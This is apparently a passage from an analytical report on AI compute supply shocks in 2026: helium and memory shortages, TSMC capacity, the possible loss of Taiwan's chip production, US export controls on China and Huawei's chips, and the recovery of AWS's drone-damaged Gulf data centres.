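For helium, *s* is 0.24 and 1 − *L* is 0.67. Supply could fall by three-quarters before a chip industry that outbid all other buyers ran short. The condition assumes that helium can reach the highest bidder, but the gas is difficult to transport because it has to stay extremely cold, and governments can override prices. Taiwan, for example, might ration electricity in a severe shortage, though Epoch AI suspects that chip plants would be the last industrial customers to lose power.

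Epoch AI was more worried about businesses with thinner margins. It rated the risk as medium for data centres in Europe and Asia, where higher power prices could end some planned projects, and medium to high for those in the Gulf states. It rated the risk highest for Gulf investment in AI.

### What happened to helium and chips after April

Despite the April 2026 ceasefire, the strait was still effectively closed in October, seven months after Iranian strikes damaged Qatar's main gas and helium plant, and the price of helium for immediate delivery had tripled (CBS News, *Helium is way more important than you might think*). Taiwan was especially exposed because it had bought nearly 88% of its imported rare gases, which include helium, from Qatar in 2025, up from 46% four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). China removed another source on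 10 July when it temporarily banned helium exports.

Chipmakers still found replacement supplies. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and other noble gases to those countries by mid-July. American helium exports have risen 70% since the war began. Shortages mostly affected less profitable users. A University of Chicago laboratory that needs helium to cool its magnets told CBS News (*Helium in short supply as Iran war continues*) that its supplier had cut deliveries to half of the previous year's amount. One of the three suppliers to Polar Semiconductor, a smaller American chipmaker, has restricted its allocations.

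No chip plants were known to have closed by November. Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) quotes a chemistry professor who hadn't heard of any closures, and SK Hynix had said earlier in the year that there was "almost no chance" it would be affected. Neither is strong evidence, since the professor doesn't work in the industry and SK Hynix has an obvious reason to sound confident. TSMC's accounts are better evidence. Its third-quarter revenue was 41% higher in dollars than a year earlier, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. Its gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points from the previous quarter, but the company attributed that mainly to starting up its newest process. Growth that strong rules out a serious loss of output, though not a small one.

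Epoch AI's forecast about chip plants has held for more than half a year, even though the closure became worse than it was when Epoch AI wrote. The forecast may not hold indefinitely, because some helium suppliers are drawing on underground reserves and the United States cannot make up for Qatar forever. Estimates of how quickly the shortage could end also differ. A consultant quoted in Marketplace's *Helium is back on the U.S. list of 'critical materials'* (2026) said it would probably be over the day after the strait opened, whereas Qatar has said that its plant needs at least three years to return to full operation. Both can be right only if the plant can produce a lot of helium before the repairs are finished, and nobody has published how badly the strikes damaged the part that produces helium.

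### Shortages that money cannot relieve quickly

Outbidding works for helium because most helium goes to someone else. Nearly all HBM goes into AI chips, so *s* is close to 1 and any loss of supply means fewer AI chips. Nvidia can pay more and take memory from a rival chip designer, but that only changes which developers go short. (Export controls have given Chinese developers an HBM shortage of their own.)

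Memory was scarce in 2026 even though no plant had stopped. Asia Tech Feed's *Semiconductors Outlook H2 2026–2027* (2026) cites a Gartner forecast that DRAM prices would rise 125% over the year, with relief only in late 2027. It also reports a forecast that demand for HBM would grow 68% in 2027. Higher prices lead memory makers to produce more HBM and less of other products, but converting production lines takes time, and building new ones takes longer.

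Apple's experience suggests that even a very profitable buyer can be left waiting for parts. According to TechSpot, about $1 billion worth of finished iPhone processors sat at TSMC before the launch of Apple's 2026 phones because Apple and its assemblers didn't have enough DRAM. People involved still expected to meet initial demand. A stock of one component is of little use when another is missing, and the same is true of AI processors waiting for HBM.

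TSMC's own capacity is the other limit. In January 2026 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that the cloud companies, which are his customers' customers, had told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and that he should solve that before worrying about power. The shortage goes back to 2023 and 2024, when, as Stratechery points out, TSMC reduced its investment in both years just as spending on AI data centres took off. Wei said that a new plant takes two to three years to build, so the $52 to $56 billion that TSMC planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to that year's supply and only a little to 2027's. He expected the real increase in 2028 and 2029.

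By October TSMC had raised its planned spending for the year to between $60 and $64 billion. It had almost 25 construction projects under way, according to 张. A second Arizona plant should start production in the third quarter of 2027, earlier than planned, and an additional plant in Taiwan for 3-nanometre chips should follow in the first half of 2028. Customers' money is paying for new capacity, but it will arrive too late to help anyone who runs short this year.

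AI companies could try to outbid TSMC's other customers in the meantime, but their gains would be limited. High-performance computing, a category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, and smartphones brought in 21%. If all smartphone production switched to high-performance computing and earned the same revenue, that category would get a one-time increase of about 31%. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of AI chips sold grows 2.5-fold a year, so this increase would equal about three and a half months of growth. AI chips might also displace other processors within the category, which would raise the figure somewhat.

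Chip supply is still growing, and developers receive more computing power each quarter than they did the quarter before, but demand has grown faster. A supply chain with no spare capacity can't easily make up a loss. If a plant already running at full capacity stops for a month, it permanently loses that month's wafers.

### Estimates for the loss of Taiwan's production

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics modelled a blockade and a war that cut off Taiwan. It estimated from 2024 capacity that losing Taiwan would remove 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) and 31% of less advanced ones. In the blockade scenario, output of phones and other advanced electronics falls by 60%. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting chips and shipping breaks down, and output of these electronics outside China falls by 75%.

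These are assumptions about the first year, in which output falls in step with chip supply. Bloomberg Economics notes that stockpiles could reduce the impact. For AI, the initial loss would be larger than 62%, because AI developers don't use most of the chips that Samsung and Intel make elsewhere.

Estimates of how long recovery would take vary widely. The forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* links to one estimate of 20 months and another of 15 years. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecast of AI progress, says only that the move to new plants would take years. In the ChinaTalk interview, from soon after Nancy Pelosi's August 2022 visit to Taiwan, Eric Breckenfeld of the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, put the setback at a decade or more.

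| Estimate | What it measures | Where it comes from | Stated basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 months | other firms catching up with TSMC | a report linked in *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* | the post gives none |
| "Years" | moving production to Samsung, Intel and TSMC's plants abroad | *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* | no free capacity, redesign of chips, slow start-up |
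| At least a decade | rebuilding TSMC's abilities without its engineers | Breckenfeld, in ChinaTalk | loss of skilled staff and unwritten knowledge |
| Perhaps 15 years | world chip output at the level of the early 2000s | the introduction to the ChinaTalk interview | delays in plants, tools and know-how, with no model |

Even with its own staff and suppliers, TSMC needs two to three years to build one new plant. The 20-month figure is shorter than that, so it can't be the time needed to replace Taiwan's production volume. It might be the time a rival would need to match TSMC's technology in existing plants, which would give developers good chips again but far fewer of them. The post doesn't give the report's assumptions, so there is no way to tell whether the figure means this.

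The 15-year figure has the opposite problem. Bloomberg Economics estimates that 38% of the most advanced capacity and 69% of the rest are outside Taiwan, and those plants are far more advanced than any in the early 2000s. World output could fall to the level of that period only if those plants also lost most of their production, perhaps because they couldn't get Taiwanese materials, and didn't recover it. ChinaTalk doesn't argue that this would happen. In the sentence that gives the 15-year figure, ChinaTalk also says the world would need "decades" to regain the lost capabilities, which doesn't fit with 15 years.

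Breckenfeld's estimate of a decade assumes a worst case in which no Taiwanese engineers could help. He argued that new plants might then open within a few years but produce too many faulty chips. Hassan Khan, the other guest, thought that some experts would leave and eventually bring their knowledge to plants elsewhere. Breckenfeld's assumption was more reasonable in 2022 than it is now. TSMC's Arizona plant was already producing chips by December 2025, according to Semafor's *Taiwan ramps up plans for overseas chipmaking as threat from China looms* (2025), so some of the experience now exists outside Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Taiwanese research firm says TSMC will maintain foundry lead* reports a forecast that the United States will reach 28% of leading-edge production by 2032.

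A shortage of equipment would delay even a well-staffed recovery. Every company and government trying to replace Taiwan's chip production would be ordering machines from ASML at the same time, and ASML couldn't suddenly make several times as many.

I expect Arizona's plants would keep supplying some AI chips if their owners could package the chips outside Taiwan. New plants started immediately would add to that supply after about three years at the earliest, and returning to Taiwan's former volume would take well over five. Nobody has published a model of this recovery for AI chips in particular, so these estimates have a wide margin of error.

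### What developers notice first

A stoppage at a chip plant has no immediate effect on a developer's data centres. Breckenfeld said that in a world without Taiwan's chips, "you only have the chips you already have", so cloud companies would stop growing but not shut down. A training run that already has its chips can finish.

The first sign of an interruption in chip production is late deliveries, which may not begin for months. Suppose that fabrication halts for two months while everything else keeps running. The packaging lines use up their stock of processors, server makers use up the packaged chips, and data centres install the servers that have already arrived. Chip sales continue for some weeks, and the backlog of uninstalled chips lasts another three to six months. The developer might therefore not miss any chips until four months or more after the halt began, when the plant has been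 running again for at least two months. The gap still lasts about two months, because the restarted plant's first wafers also have to go through every later step.

If HBM had been the missing part, TSMC would have kept making processors, and a backlog of them would have been ready to package when the memory arrived. Developers could then have recovered some of what they had lost if the packaging lines and memory makers could work faster than normal, but in 2026 neither had much spare capacity.

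Rental prices can rise before chip deliveries fall, because owners of installed chips would know that fewer were coming and could charge more for short-term rentals straight away. A developer with multi-year contracts would keep its current chips at the agreed price and mainly lose the growth it had planned. A developer that relied on short-term capacity, as Anthropic did for $5 billion of its compute in the third quarter of 2026, could pay more for the same chips or lose them to a higher bidder, even while every data centre was still working normally.

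In a long stoppage, developers would keep old chips they had meant to retire and postpone building data centers they could no longer fill. The number of installed chips would begin to shrink only after that, as chips broke and could not be replaced.

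## What export controls have done to Chinese developers

The United States has limited the sale of AI chips to China since October 2022, which is the longest observed restriction of compute supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes the rules, says they are meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make advanced chips that matter for military advantage. Chinese developers have still kept releasing strong models, and people disagree about what to conclude from this about the controls.

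### Restrictions and reversals, 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule restricted chips based on their arithmetic speed and the speed of their connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Chinese customers bought roughly 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in the year these chips were legal.

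Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that in October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced connection speed with performance density, which relates a chip's speed to its size, in its test for restricting chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had about 15% of the arithmetic speed of its H200 but very fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before the United States stopped the sales in April 2025. The bureau had also restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more chipmaking equipment in December 2024.

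From mid-2025, Beijing was also restricting imports of AI chips. Washington briefly allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China again, and Nvidia promised Chinese customers about 700,000 of them, but Beijing told companies to stop buying them, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban*.

The same thing happened on a larger scale with the H200. In December 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025) described plans for a first delivery of 40,000 to 80,000 chips. The formal rule followed in January 2026. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists its conditions, which include testing in the United States, a 25% tariff, and a cap on shipments at half the number sold to American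 customers.

Beijing then withheld approval for large imports. In November 2026, CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cited two unnamed people as saying that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, and another as saying that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but has now stopped shipping them. The halt may not be aimed at China, since Nvidia's interim chief executive told CNBC that the company no longer ships the H200 anywhere, according to Report's *Nvidia больше не поставляет в Китай ИИ-чипы H200* (2026).

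The newest rule, issued on 19 November 2026, covers chip rental. After 2023, Chinese companies couldn't legally buy the best chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence for chips going to any data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Companies already providing more than that have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the effects should start to show after mid-February 2027.

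### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk tried to count every chip that Chinese organisations own or rent, mostly up to the end of 2025. Its total is equivalent to 2.8 million H100s.

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Epoch AI's estimates of Nvidia and AMD sales |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | simulations based on reported cases |
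| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Epoch AI's data and company reports |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | simulation based on known projects, plus an allowance for unknown ones |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million | sum of the four |

That is about a seventh of the 20 million H100e that chipmakers had sold worldwide, and 1.6 times what OpenAI was using. Only about 1.8 million H100e of it is physically in China, or 9% of the world total, which is close to Epoch AI's finding that about 10% of the compute added since 2022 went to China.

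The range for the total is probably too wide for the method. Its low and high ends are almost exactly the sums of the four parts' low and high ends, which would be right only if all four estimates erred in the same direction. If the errors were independent, the range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. But the inputs are unreliable. ChinaTalk's simulation put smuggling in 2025 at 240,000 H100e, then at 312,000 after news broke of an alleged plot to sell China $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips.

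A second ChinaTalk writer, Nick Corvino, instead estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two writers compared results only after finishing, so the agreement is encouraging. But the close match is partly luck, because two estimates this uncertain could easily have differed by a million.

A reader of the article suggested another possible check, a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the figure refers to 16-bit calculations, which is not far from ChinaTalk's 1.8 million inside China, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit calculations.

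The unit also understates China's inference capacity. An H20 counts as 0.15 H100e because its arithmetic is slow, yet ChinaTalk describes it as arguably better than an H100 for serving models. If each H20 counted as one H100, the total would rise to about 4.1 million. That total would better reflect how many users Chinese companies can serve, though it would be a poor measure of training capacity.

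By the same count, the 600,000 H200s reportedly held in Hong Kong would add a third to the compute inside China. They exceed all the chips China has legally imported, and also all those it has smuggled in, when each group is counted separately. Washington has approved sales of these H200s, so American controls are no longer directly keeping them out.

### What a megawatt yields with Chinese chips

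Power capacity is a misleading measure of Chinese compute. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses Ascend 910B and 910C chips, has computing capacity equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s on 170 MW of IT power. The same power could run about 117,000 actual H100s, or enough Nvidia GB200s to match about 206,000 H100s.

Part of the gap may be due to empty racks rather than inefficient chips. Epoch AI reduces its chip counts because only about 76% of the racks in the area are reportedly occupied. If its power figure covers the full buildings, filling every rack would bring the site to about 107,000 H100e, or around 630 per megawatt. That is close to the H100's figure but only half the GB200's.

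Epoch AI expects compute per megawatt to fall as the site grows, because the last building will use the newer Ascend 950. It projects 141,000 H100e on 351 MW in early 2028, or about 400 per megawatt. The 950 counts as about 0.5 H100e, based on its 8-bit speed, while the 910C counts as 0.77. Part of this drop comes from Epoch AI's counting method. The 910C doesn't support the 8-bit format, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's. But the 950 also contains much less silicon, for reasons related to the export controls.

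An analyst who knew only that the site had 351 MW and assumed it held GB200s would overestimate its compute threefold. A country with enough electricity can make up for inefficient chips by running more of them, if it can make or buy them.

### Why Huawei cannot yet replace Nvidia

Huawei is China's leading AI chip designer. Epoch AI's 2026 report on the company estimates that it will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips that year, with the combined computing capacity of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips with the capacity of 23 million H100s. Huawei's output would have under 4% of the capacity of Nvidia's, or 6% at the high end of Epoch AI's range.

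Memory limits Huawei's production more than anything else. In the last months of 2024, before the HBM controls took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Its estimates show how much of this year's production still depends on foreign memory. The compute figures below are approximate and count each 910C as 0.77 H100e and each 950 as about half an H100e.

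| Memory in the chips | Chips made in 2026 | Approximate compute |
|---|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 380,000 H100e |
| Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by 2025 | 430,000 | 330,000 H100e |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 120,000 H100e |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 H100e |

More than 40% of the compute in Huawei's output this year relies on foreign HBM. Epoch AI's figures for smuggled HBM are speculative because it infers them from unusual jumps in the revenue of two Samsung distributors. It estimates that if Huawei had only Chinese HBM, its output would stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028, when Huawei would produce about a million H100 equivalents a year.

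That forecast leaves out chips with slower memory, which provide three times as much compute this year as those with Chinese HBM. Huawei's roadmap through 2029 shows no plans for more of them, but Epoch AI notes that a bad enough memory shortage could change that. The 1% figure is therefore better read as a forecast of what Chinese HBM can support than of everything Huawei can make without foreign parts.

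Export controls also limit chip fabrication in China. Many of the processor dies (the individual pieces of silicon) in the 910C reportedly came from TSMC, and Epoch AI says Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers in 2024 through a shell company. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The controls deny SMIC the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does.

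SMIC's less mature process also makes large dies expensive. If defects are spread evenly across a wafer, the share of dies that work (the yield) falls exponentially with their area:

yield = e^(−defect density × die area)

Epoch AI's example assumes that 70% of 137 mm² phone chips work, in which case only 12% of 800 mm² dies made on the same process would. The same formula gives about 18% for the 665 mm² dies in Huawei's 910C and 35% for the 400 mm² dies in the 950. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it would yield more than three times as many good ones. This difference is probably why Huawei accepted a smaller chip.

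Huawei's CANN software is far less mature than Nvidia's CUDA, so developers probably get less useful work out of an H100e of Ascend chips than an H100e of Nvidia chips.

Some assessments of Huawei's chips are more optimistic. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* describes the Ascend line as increasingly serviceable for national and commercial use, especially as yields improve. Huawei also connects far more chips in one fast network than Nvidia does. It plans systems of 8,192 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, although distant chips in the larger system must share connections that can become congested. Epoch AI thinks CANN could improve quickly if Chinese developers use it heavily, report its faults and help fix them.

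Even in Epoch AI's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce only 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, at most about 18% of what Nvidia should produce in 2028. That would still equal more than half of the compute that chipmakers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The forecast suggests that the controls could help keep China well behind the United States, but that they would mostly delay Chinese developers from training a model of a given size, not prevent it.

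### The chips behind DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, one of China's leading developers, shows how the controls have affected training. It trained its V3 model, released in 2024, on chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H800. It later tried to train another model, R2, on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei reportedly sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run, and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

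DeepSeek released its next main model, V4, in April 2026. Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell* finds that V4's weights match Nvidia's Blackwell generation of chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The group, led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, found the same pattern in recent models from Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group. Earlier models from all four companies match Hopper, the generation before Blackwell.

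The method relies on the random numbers that a developer assigns to a model's weights before training. The software divides the work of assigning them among the chip's processor blocks, so the number of blocks affects which weight gets which number. Hopper chips have 132 blocks, the B200 and B300 have 148, and the GB200 and GB300 have 152. Traces of the starting values survive training, so the researchers generated the values that each layout would produce and looked for the one that correlated with the published weights. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* explains that the correlation broke down when the researchers changed the number of blocks.

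The researchers also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and it was correct for all of them, according to Financial Express' *Nvidia's export-restricted chips, China's AI rise*. For the smaller version of V4, they confirmed the match on real Blackwell chips and ruled out the only alternative they had found, a specially configured AMD chip.

This is strong evidence about which chips created the starting weights. Training usually happens on the same machines, but it doesn't have to. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) points out that the findings also don't show where the chips were or how DeepSeek got access to them.

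DeepSeek might have rented chips in foreign data centres. When a whole training run fits inside one data centre, the chips need fast connections to each other but not to China. ChinaTalk's view that latency makes foreign data centres unsuitable for Chinese developers' large training runs is therefore unconvincing in such cases. One of ChinaTalk's readers suggested that Chinese rules on sending user data abroad are a bigger obstacle.

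Whether renting was legal is also disputed. Tom's Hardware found no law against it, but according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), the Bureau now says its 2023 rule already prohibited it.

Rented clusters can be large. The Wall Street Journal reported that 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia were for use by ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At about 2.5 H100e each, they would provide around 90,000 H100e, more than Huawei's Horinger site, while using less than half as much power.

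Unemployment Labs' rough cost estimates suggest that a final training run takes few chips. It estimates that some of the clusters behind these models cost $200 million to $300 million, at about $70,000 per chip, which implies roughly 2,900 to 4,300 Blackwells. That is at most 11,000 H100e, or 0.4% of ChinaTalk's national total. The researchers say they aren't confident in their chip counts, but even ten times as many chips would be only a small part of China's compute. The controls could therefore cut the national supply severely without stopping a leading developer from finishing a model. The loss would more likely fall on experiments and inference.

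### Serving users with fewer chips

Beijing seems to want companies to save the best foreign chips for training. CNA cites a July report by The Information that officials would let companies buy a limited number of H200s for training, probably fewer than 200,000 in total, but wanted companies to use Chinese chips for inference.

Huawei's designs divide the work in the same way. One version of the Ascend 950 uses the slower memory and processes the user's input, a stage of inference that needs a lot of calculation but less memory speed. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for a second version that can generate the answer efficiently.

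Chinese companies are also buying weaker foreign hardware in bulk. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had together ordered over 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a graphics card that complies with the export rules. The cards would cost over $35 billion at list price. Similar cards suit the input-processing stage of inference, so the companies probably want these at least partly for that. They would have little reason to order so many of these cards if they could freely buy Nvidia's best chips.

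Developers have said little in public about what they lack. An exception is Tencent's president, Martin Lau, who said the November rule on renting "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Tencent would benefit if the rule were softened, but as a listed company it also has reasons not to tell investors that it has fallen behind.

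### Whether the controls have failed

Critics of the controls argue that Chinese developers should have run short of compute after four years of restrictions, but their models are still close to those of the American leaders. While running Nvidia, Jensen Huang argued that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese competitors. Critics can also cite the Blackwell findings, because the restricted chips seem to have reached Chinese developers anyway.

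Those findings also weaken the case that Chinese developers can do without American chips. If DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, which are among the best chips available, the model's quality isn't evidence of what the company could do under an effective ban. The controls also had a more modest goal than stopping Chinese AI. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes the December 2024 rules as aimed at delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its chip industry.

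Supporters of the controls add that much of the effect is still to come. Chinese developers could legally buy H800s until October 2023, and the H800 was good enough to train the models of 2024. Huawei has been able to use stockpiled HBM for two years. Even after the stockpile runs out, the effect on models will take time to appear. Epoch AI assumes five months between starting an HBM wafer and finishing the chip that uses it, and developers then have to install the chips and train on them. A shortage that begins at the end of 2026 might not affect released models until 2028.

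The stockpile and the new rule on renting now make it possible to test this argument with fairly specific predictions. Without such predictions, its supporters could keep changing the date, which would make the argument hard to refute.

| Evidence | If the controls have failed | If the effect is delayed or falls on inference |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's output in 2027 | keeps growing fast without foreign HBM | stalls or falls |
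| Chip prices inside China | close to prices abroad | several times higher |
| Models trained after February 2027 | no further behind American ones | further behind within a year or two |
| Service to users | grows as fast as demand | developers ration access, raise prices or run smaller models |

Prices already support the second reading. A person familiar with the unofficial market told Reuters that sellers were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s at the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Blackwell servers cost more than 20 million yuan. If those servers also hold eight chips, each chip costs over $370,000, more than five times Unemployment Labs' figure of $70,000. These are asking prices from a single source, and Beijing's import limits also push them up. Still, sellers couldn't ask for so much if smuggling or Chinese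 chips had met the demand.

Price data cannot show how much compute China would have had without the controls. Chinese companies might have bought several times as many Nvidia chips, or Beijing might have limited imports anyway to protect Huawei. Huawei would have had access to TSMC's factories and foreign HBM but would have faced more competition from Nvidia. A fair comparison would have to subtract any growth in Chinese chipmaking that the controls caused.

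Even a large effect could be hard to see in the models. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year, so a country with half the compute it would otherwise have had is only about nine months behind in physical compute. Differences between individual developers could easily hide a gap of that size. People also disagree about whether scarcity slows or encourages progress in algorithms.

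The new rule on renting offers a better test than another comparison of benchmark scores. It takes effect on a known date and threatens over a third of the compute in ChinaTalk's estimate, and some developers rent far more abroad than others. If the heavy renters fall behind Chinese competitors that mostly use chips in China, the loss of compute is the likely reason. Outsiders would need to know how much each developer rents, but the four major American cloud companies did not answer when ChinaTalk asked how much of their compute serves Chinese firms. The rule requires suppliers to check the customers of foreign data centres, so the Bureau may soon have much better data than anyone else, though it may not publish them.

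## Data-centre outages and the time needed to recover

A data-centre outage takes working chips offline, whereas export controls and chip shortages slow the arrival of new ones. The size of the loss depends mostly on how long the chips stay off.

Many outages damage nothing and end the same day. On 11 November 2026, customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, had trouble starting new machines in Tokyo for almost six hours. According to AWS's *Elevated API issues and Launch Failures* (2026), machines already running kept working. A training run in progress would therefore probably have lost nothing. By contrast, Iranian drones damaged AWS's sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, and neither region had returned to normal eight months later.

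### The stages of a recovery

After physical damage, an operator goes through roughly five stages of recovery, which can overlap. One hall may be running again while engineers still can't enter another.

| Stage | What happens | What sets its length |
|---|---|---|
| Make safe | Firefighters finish, engineers check the structure, the authorities let staff back in | extent of the damage, official permission, whether the danger has passed |
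| Restore power and cooling | Engineers repair or replace electrical and cooling equipment and test it | whether the equipment survived, availability of spares |
| Inspect and replace equipment | Staff test servers, clean those that smoke or water has reached, and install new ones | number of machines, type of damage, supply of servers |
| Restore data | Staff repair storage or copy data back from another site | whether another copy exists, its size |
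| Bring services back | Engineers restart systems in order and readmit users | how far systems depend on each other |

The first stage can delay all the others. In the UAE, the fire department cut the power while it fought the fire, and AWS then had to wait for permission to turn it back on. Power and cooling have to return together, because the servers would overheat without cooling.

Inspection takes longer at bigger sites. A site with 100 MW of IT power could hold about 48,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips, or nearly 670 racks. If its staff could clear ten racks a day (a hypothetical rate), they would need 67 days, and capacity would return gradually over that time.

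The data stage is quick if a recent copy exists elsewhere, but may be impossible if none does. The order of work matters in the last stage. AWS worked first on its main storage and database services because many of its other services depend on them.

### Measuring lost compute-time

Two sites can both take six months to recover and lose very different amounts of compute. Lost compute-time is the area between normal and actual capacity on a graph against time:

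lost compute-time = ∫ (normal capacity − actual capacity) dt

The integral runs from the start of the outage to full recovery. With capacity in H100e and time in months, the result is in H100e-months. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical site with 100,000 H100e.

| Course of the recovery | Lost compute-time |
|---|---|
| Everything off for six months, then back at once | 600,000 H100e-months |
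| Steady return from zero to full capacity over six months | 300,000 H100e-months |
| Half back after one month, the rest after six | 350,000 H100e-months |
| Nothing for five months, steady return during the sixth | 550,000 H100e-months |

A site with 100,000 H100e of capacity that recovers steadily over six months loses 300,000 H100e-months of compute (½ × 6 months × 100,000 H100e), half as much as if it were fully offline for the whole period. Restoring half the site early saves nearly as much, even if the other half takes the full six months. An estimate of recovery time therefore needs the capacity expected back on at least one earlier date, as well as the end date.

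Normal capacity means what the site would have had without the outage, which may be more than it had when the outage began. Suppose the owner had planned to double the site to 200,000 H100e over the same six months. A steady return to the old 100,000 would then leave the site 100,000 H100e short of plan throughout, for a total loss of 600,000 H100e-months.

### The damage to AWS's Gulf regions

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three availability zones, which are physically separate but within 100 km of each other (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*). Customers who spread their work over several zones should be able to keep running if one fails.

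At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March 2026, the day after the Iran war began, a strike started a fire at a data centre in one of the three zones in AWS's UAE region. AWS initially expected recovery to take several hours. Customers who used several zones were not affected, but extra demand meant longer waits for new machines in the other two. Roughly 17 hours later, another UAE zone and one in Bahrain lost power. AWS could no longer start new machines anywhere in the UAE region, and its main storage service there, designed to survive the loss of one zone, began to fail.

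On 2 March AWS said recovery would take "at least a day". It had to repair buildings, power and cooling, coordinate with the local authorities and make sure its staff would be safe. Later that day it confirmed that drones had directly struck two facilities in the UAE and damaged one in Bahrain by landing nearby. Firefighting had also caused water damage in some places. AWS now expected a "prolonged" recovery, but a few hours later it was still telling UAE customers that recovery would take "at least a day".

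That phrase gave only a minimum. By mid-November, anyone who had planned around it as an estimate would have been wrong by a factor of more than 250. AWS probably couldn't have given a useful upper limit in the first days, because it was still assessing the damage and the attacks had not ended.

Some services came back much faster than the buildings. By 3 March, customers in the UAE could save and retrieve new files, though access to many older files depended on repairs. Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026) reports that the software company, which used the damaged region, had moved all its Middle East services to a backup region by the morning of 3 March, with nearly everything working. Its customers' outage lasted less than two days, although the outage at the site is still going on.

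Some customers could not move abroad because banks, hospitals and government agencies must in some cases keep their data inside the country by law (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Several large UAE banks reported outages, and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem went down. Christian calls the disruption regional and global, whereas Chan calls it localised and limited. Chan's description fits AWS's statements better, because AWS was sending customers to its regions in Europe, Asia and the United States, which were working.

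After 3 March, AWS sent updates only to affected customers and published nothing on its status page until 30 April. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) covers part of this period. MongoDB, which runs databases for other companies on AWS, initially expected its Bahrain databases to stay up. On 26 March it reported that customers could no longer modify them. By 1 April the databases had stopped working, and customers could neither move them nor restore them from backups. AWS dates the loss of a second Bahrain zone to April, slightly later than MongoDB's reports suggest. Either way, customers had more than three weeks to get their data out, and AWS says most of them did.

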